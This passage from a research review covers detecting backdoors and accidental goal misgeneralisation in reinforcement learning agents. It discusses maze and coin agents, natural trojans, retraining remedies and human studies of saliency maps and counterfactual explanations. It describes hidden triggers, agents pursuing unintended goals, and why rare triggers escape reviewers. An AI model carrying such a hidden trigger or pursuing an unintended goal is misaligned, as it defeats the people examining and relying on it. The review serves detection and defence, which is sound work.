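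These tests also did not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a feature that responded to it could raise the value estimate even if the agent would not go to a coin placed elsewhere. Finding out requires testing the agent on levels where the coin is in a different place.

The method also works worst where accidental dependencies are most likely. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether the agents' features were interpretable. On average, they accepted 20% of the features for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels completed only 62% to 64% of new levels, and their features often focused on irrelevant background objects. The judgements of interpretability were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess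 which agent they were looking at.

### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

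Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4%. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network marked the position of the cheese. They tested these channels in 200 mazes by replacing their activity with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's preferred action at the split changed in 40% of cases. In the control, where the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11% of cases, which shows that the channels also carry a little information about other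 things.

Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, but could not send it everywhere. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways to track the cheese.

For someone looking for a hidden dependency, the main limitation is that these channels represented the intended goal. The researchers had less success with the unwanted goal, the corner. They calculated how the network's activity changed when they extended the maze towards the top right. Adding this change to the activity made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

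*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied similar methods to a language model that navigates a grid. The researchers could decode the approximate positions of the agent and its goal from the model's internal activity, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with these positions. The same limitation applies, since decoding the intended goal does not rule out another one.

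### Telling an accident from an attack

A small patch that makes an agent fail is not proof of an attack, and neither is a damaging sequence of moves. Reese and colleagues looked for natural trojans among the clean image and text models in the TrojAI competitions. In most rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly judged 4% to 14% of the clean models to be backdoored. In one text round, half of these misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11. That dataset may have taught the models a bad shortcut, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on it.

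A more direct test used models that classify traffic signs. The evaluation team searched for small patches that made each model misread a sign. In backdoored models, the most successful patches often had the same effect as the planted trigger. After the team excluded such patches, the remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. A trigger search can therefore succeed on a model that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues came to prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended the fault.

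The best evidence about where an agent's failure came from is whether other agents share it. If several agents trained independently in the same environment fail in the same way, the environment is probably the cause. The Pong weakness appeared in SCoBots and in several kinds of pixel-based agents, so an attacker probably did not plant it. If only the suspect agent fails, the cause could be a backdoor or an accident in one training run. Training a few more agents with different random seeds would show how common such accidents are.

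The examiner can also ask whether the agent could have learned the dependency in ordinary training. An agent could learn to rely on the opponent's paddle because it was a good guide to the ball, or to run right because that always led to the coin. But a patch never appears in the corner in ordinary Pong, so an agent can't learn a particular response to one there. A clean network might still react to such a patch by chance, as the traffic-sign models did, so the examiner still needs to compare the agent with others.

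Another clue is what change makes the agent fail. Agents with accidental dependencies often fail when a helpful cue is hidden or moved, while a typical backdoored agent fails when something is added. Both patterns have exceptions. Vyas and colleagues' trigger was a *missing* brick, and the background shape that looked like a coin was an unintended addition.

None of this evidence can establish intent. An attacker who controls the training levels could put the coin at the end of every one and deliver an agent that ignores coins elsewhere. A careless developer could produce an identical network by accident.

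### When the cause changes the remedy

The distinction matters most when the developer decides how to retrain. Retraining with clean data and trusted software should remove a planted backdoor, even if the training levels stay the same, but it is likely to reproduce an accidental dependency. Langosco and colleagues found that the fault returned when they repeated their training with different random seeds. Buying a replacement from another supplier may not help if that supplier trained its agent in the same game.

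To remove an accidental dependency, the developer has to separate the misleading cue from the real one. This can take little data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Both fixes require the developer to know which cue to vary, and an explanation can help identify it.

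If the developer does not know the cue, training on random variations may not be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 level in 10,000, and an agent that ignores it there loses a reward of 10. This lowers its average reward by only 0.001, so the training signal to correct it is weak. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. The regret in the rare level is the full 10, so training that minimises the largest expected regret concentrates on such levels. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting, where maximising the average return does not. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than random variation but did not always find the ideal policy.

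After finding a planted backdoor, the examiner would also have to check the supplier's other agents, look for further triggers and find out how the attacker got access to the training. For an accidental dependency, the examiner would instead have to check other agents trained in the same environment.

While the agent is still in use, though, it makes little difference whether anyone planted the fault. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to exploit natural trojans just as they exploit planted ones. An opponent who learns that the Pong agent relies on the other paddle's movements can beat it by keeping that paddle still. The operator therefore has to prevent that situation or withdraw the agent.

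## What people can see in an explanation

Saliency maps of the Pong agents highlighted the opponent's paddle, but nobody recognised this as a weakness until researchers read a decision tree. A correct explanation can still fail if the reader doesn't notice the problem it shows. Several studies have therefore tested whether people spot a faulty agent more often with an explanation than by watching it play.

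In an early survey by Greydanus and colleagues, 68% of 31 students shown saliency maps named the hint pixels as the overfitted agent's main source of information, but 26% still judged that agent to be the more robust of the two. All the students had already watched the videos without the maps, so some of the improvement with the maps may come from a second viewing.

### Redrawing the frame

A counterfactual state is a game frame changed just enough that the agent would choose a different action. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if one enemy were missing. Olson, Khanna and colleagues generate such frames with a set of neural networks in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021).

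1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. It trains against another network that tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, so it learns to leave out whatever reveals the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It needs the probabilities to draw the details that the encoder left out.
3. The method then looks for the smallest change in the agent's internal activity that would make it choose another action, a′. If z₀ is a compressed version of the current activity, it looks for the z that minimises ‖z − z₀‖² while making a′ the most probable action.
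4. The generator redraws the frame using the original 16 numbers and the action probabilities that follow from z.

The viewer sees the original frame, the generated frame and a picture that highlights the differences. When 30 people rated how genuine frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6, generated frames averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97.

### The agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues then asked 60 people without machine learning expertise to find a flawed Space Invaders agent, which they had trained with its own ship hidden from it. The agent scored about as well as a normal one, and they chose this flaw because people could not detect it by watching the agent play. Other flaws had been too obvious. For example, an agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half.

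Each participant played the game for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and which of four kinds of object it could not see. Next, they studied ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own notes and answered the same questions again.

Half of the participants saw counterfactual states, and the other half saw nearest-neighbour explanations. The latter are real frames, taken from 25 million recorded frames, in which the agent was in a similar internal state but acted differently.

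| | Counterfactual states | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw after the videos | 0% | 0% |
| Named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The group that saw counterfactual states improved greatly. Extra time and the chart cannot explain this, because the other group had both and did not improve. The other group's fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, and 17% is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing both the agent and the flaw at random. Yet every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful.

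The nearest neighbours were real frames, but they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. The ship never moved in the frames generated for the flawed agent, and this clue was easy to see once someone compared the two agents.

### Counterfactuals that do not change the action

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such frames change the agent's action. The researchers fed Olson and colleagues' type of counterfactual back to the same two Space Invaders agents, and only 17% to 18% produced the intended action. The agents take four frames at once as input, so the test repeated a single frame four times. This removed all signs of movement, which may have lowered the figure.

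So most of the explanations that helped people find the flawed agent were probably false as counterfactuals. They still helped because the method tends to leave unchanged any object the agent ignores, which lets people spot an agent that cannot see its ship. But they would not reliably tell an examiner what change would make the agent act differently.

GANterfactual-RL uses a simpler method, borrowed from programs that turn pictures of horses into zebras. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to convert frames from one group to another. The generator must produce realistic frames that a second network assigns to the new action, and be able to convert them back. The method needs only recorded frames and actions, not the agent's internals. The agents chose the intended action for 53% to 70% of the generated frames in Space Invaders, and three Pac-Man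 agents did so for 46% to 59%.

The Pac-Man agents had different rewards, so one hunted blue ghosts, one sought power pills and one avoided ghosts. In a study, 81 people saw five important moments from each agent's play, and two of the three groups also saw counterfactuals. Participants then had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL.

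This improvement may be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This rule and other checks removed 7 of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and none in the control group, so the people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more attentive than those in the control group.

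Understanding the agents better did not help people choose between them. When asked which agent should play on their behalf to score more points or survive longer, the groups did about equally well. People were also no more satisfied with GANterfactual-RL than with no explanation. The control group, which understood the agents least, was significantly more satisfied than the group shown Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals.

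### Choosing the moments and adding saliency maps

An earlier experiment separated the effect of saliency maps from the effect of choosing which moments to show. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people short clips of three Pac-Man agents. One group saw random moments, and the other saw moments picked by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which favours states where the choice of action matters most. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the clips.

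Without saliency maps, people who saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS picked the better agent in 2.1 of 3 comparisons on average, while those who saw random clips averaged 1.63. The HIGHLIGHTS group was also better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent.

Adding saliency maps had no statistically significant effect on either task. This may be partly because participants ignored them. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their choice of objects mentioned the highlighting. The 17 participants with more AI experience seemed to compare agents better with the maps, but each group had only four or five of them. It is therefore still unclear whether saliency maps help experts, who are more likely to examine a suspect agent.

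### Splitting up the predicted reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by showing what kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The agent learns a separate action value for each type of reward c, and these add up to the usual value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c

Suppose an agent in a strategy game values one attack at 30 and another at 20. From these totals, a viewer can tell only that the agent prefers the first attack. If the explanation splits the 30 into +100 for destroying an enemy fort and −70 for damage to friendly forts, the viewer can also see that the agent expects to harm its own side.

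*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these values, drawn as bars, on 124 students from outside computer science. Each student saw the bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the agent's choice before seeing the answer and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither.

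The agent also had a fault that its behaviour did not reveal. It never attacked friendly forts unless it had no other choice, but it predicted large penalties for harming them even when it attacked enemies. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its value estimates still included those accidents. Eight students noticed this fault, all of them among the roughly 60 who saw the bars. Most of the 60 did not mention it, but the result is still some of the best evidence that an explanation can expose a fault that is invisible in play.

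More information sometimes made students' predictions worse. At three of the decisions, students who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw neither made the best. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group could do worse than guessing.

Reward decomposition also requires an agent trained to keep the types of reward separate, so an examiner usually cannot apply it to a finished policy from a supplier. The method seems worth using if such an agent is available. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined it with HIGHLIGHTS clips, and participants scored 60% of the maximum on a test of understanding.

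### Confidence without accuracy

Researchers often judge explanations by asking people to rate how clear or satisfying they find them. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings measure opinions, depend on how the questions are worded, and cannot show that an explanation serves its purpose. They recommend testing people with tasks that have a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or saying what change to the situation would alter its action. They still see ratings as a useful complement.

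Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with 100 people recruited online. They trained four Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation and picked which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each type of explanation received 400 answers.

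| Explanation | Correct | Correct when the person was confident | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they answered correctly only about half as often. With SARFA maps, they were confident in 47% of their answers, and those answers were no better than guesses. For each of the four goals, the most common answer with SARFA was wrong.

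These results look much worse than SARFA's in chess, where Puri and colleagues found that its maps helped players solve puzzles. But SARFA explains a single action, so a question about long-term goals puts it at a disadvantage. Some participants also said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions.

The agent trained to lose a life is the closest to a triggered backdoor. Even with the videos, only 45 of 100 answers about this agent were right, and in 21 people mistook it for the agent trying to survive. The study does not show that explanations are better than watching the agents play, because it had no group that only watched and its best explanation was itself a video of play.

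*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its explanations of teams of agents improved both people's predictions and their ratings. *ReShap* (2026) combines an action-prediction task with trust ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated cause-and-effect diagrams 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability. Given the results of Towers and colleagues, such ratings are weak evidence that people could use the diagrams to find a fault.

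### Faults that the reviewer never sees

In the experiments where people found a fault, they could see the evidence for it. The hint pixels were in every frame, the hidden ship was in every Space Invaders frame, and the exaggerated penalties appeared in the reward bars. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) set a task closer to an examiner's, in which 70 people, with or without explanations, had to recognise why an agent had failed, but the failure itself was again visible from the start.

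Reviewers can't find a trigger in a summary of clean episodes, however carefully they read it. If a trigger appears in one game in a thousand, a summary drawn from 50 games will almost always contain only clean episodes.

Counterfactual frames would probably not help either, because the generator is trained on recorded play. If no recording contains a patch in the corner, the generator is unlikely to draw one. Olson and colleagues also found that small objects such as shots were sometimes missing from their generated frames, so a small patch might disappear even if it was in the recordings.

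The participants also had an easier task than an examiner might. Olson and colleagues told them that one of the two agents had a malfunction, and listed four objects it might not see. An examiner may have no list of possible triggers and only one agent, which may not have a malfunction.

A search of arXiv found no study in which people were asked to find a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest study was *xSRL* (2024), which showed people an agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with a safety patch. The researchers explained the possible attacks beforehand, so nobody had to discover one. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) aimed to help developers detect abnormal behaviour, but tested its tool on only 14 people, half of them developers.

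### What to show a reviewer and what to ask

The reviewer first needs material that could contain the trigger, such as recorded failures, moments when a monitor raised an alarm, or inputs found by a trigger search. Without it, a review of ordinary play can still find the agent's constant habits, but it provides almost no evidence against a backdoor.

Video of the agent's play should come first, since it did best in Towers and colleagues' comparison. Showing a normally trained agent in the same situations also helps, because people found the blind agent by comparing it with a sighted one. Before showing people any counterfactuals, the examiner should test each one on the agent and discard those that do not change its action. One or two kinds of explanation at a time are probably enough, because extra information slowed the students in Anderson and colleagues' study and sometimes misled them.

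Clips of unusual moments can also make a sound agent look bad. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people underestimated agents after seeing summaries in which half the clips showed rare or uncertain situations. The reviewer should therefore know how the examiner chose the clips and how often the agent normally succeeds.

The questions should have answers that someone can check:

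- Is either agent faulty, and if so, which? "Neither" and "can't tell" should be possible answers.
- Which object or region is the faulty agent responding to, or failing to see?
- What would the agent do if that object moved or disappeared? The examiner can then make the change in a simulator, which Atrey and colleagues recommend for any claim based on a saliency map.
- At which moments would you take control away from the agent? *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses this question to measure trust through people's decisions as well as their ratings.

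The reviewer should answer once after watching the agent play and again after seeing the explanation, so that the examiner can tell whether the explanation changed the answer. Including clean agents and agents with known backdoors would show how often the reviewer misses a fault or reports one that isn't there. If the reviewer misses most of the known backdoors, finding nothing wrong with the suspect agent is weak evidence that it is clean, even if the reviewer feels confident.
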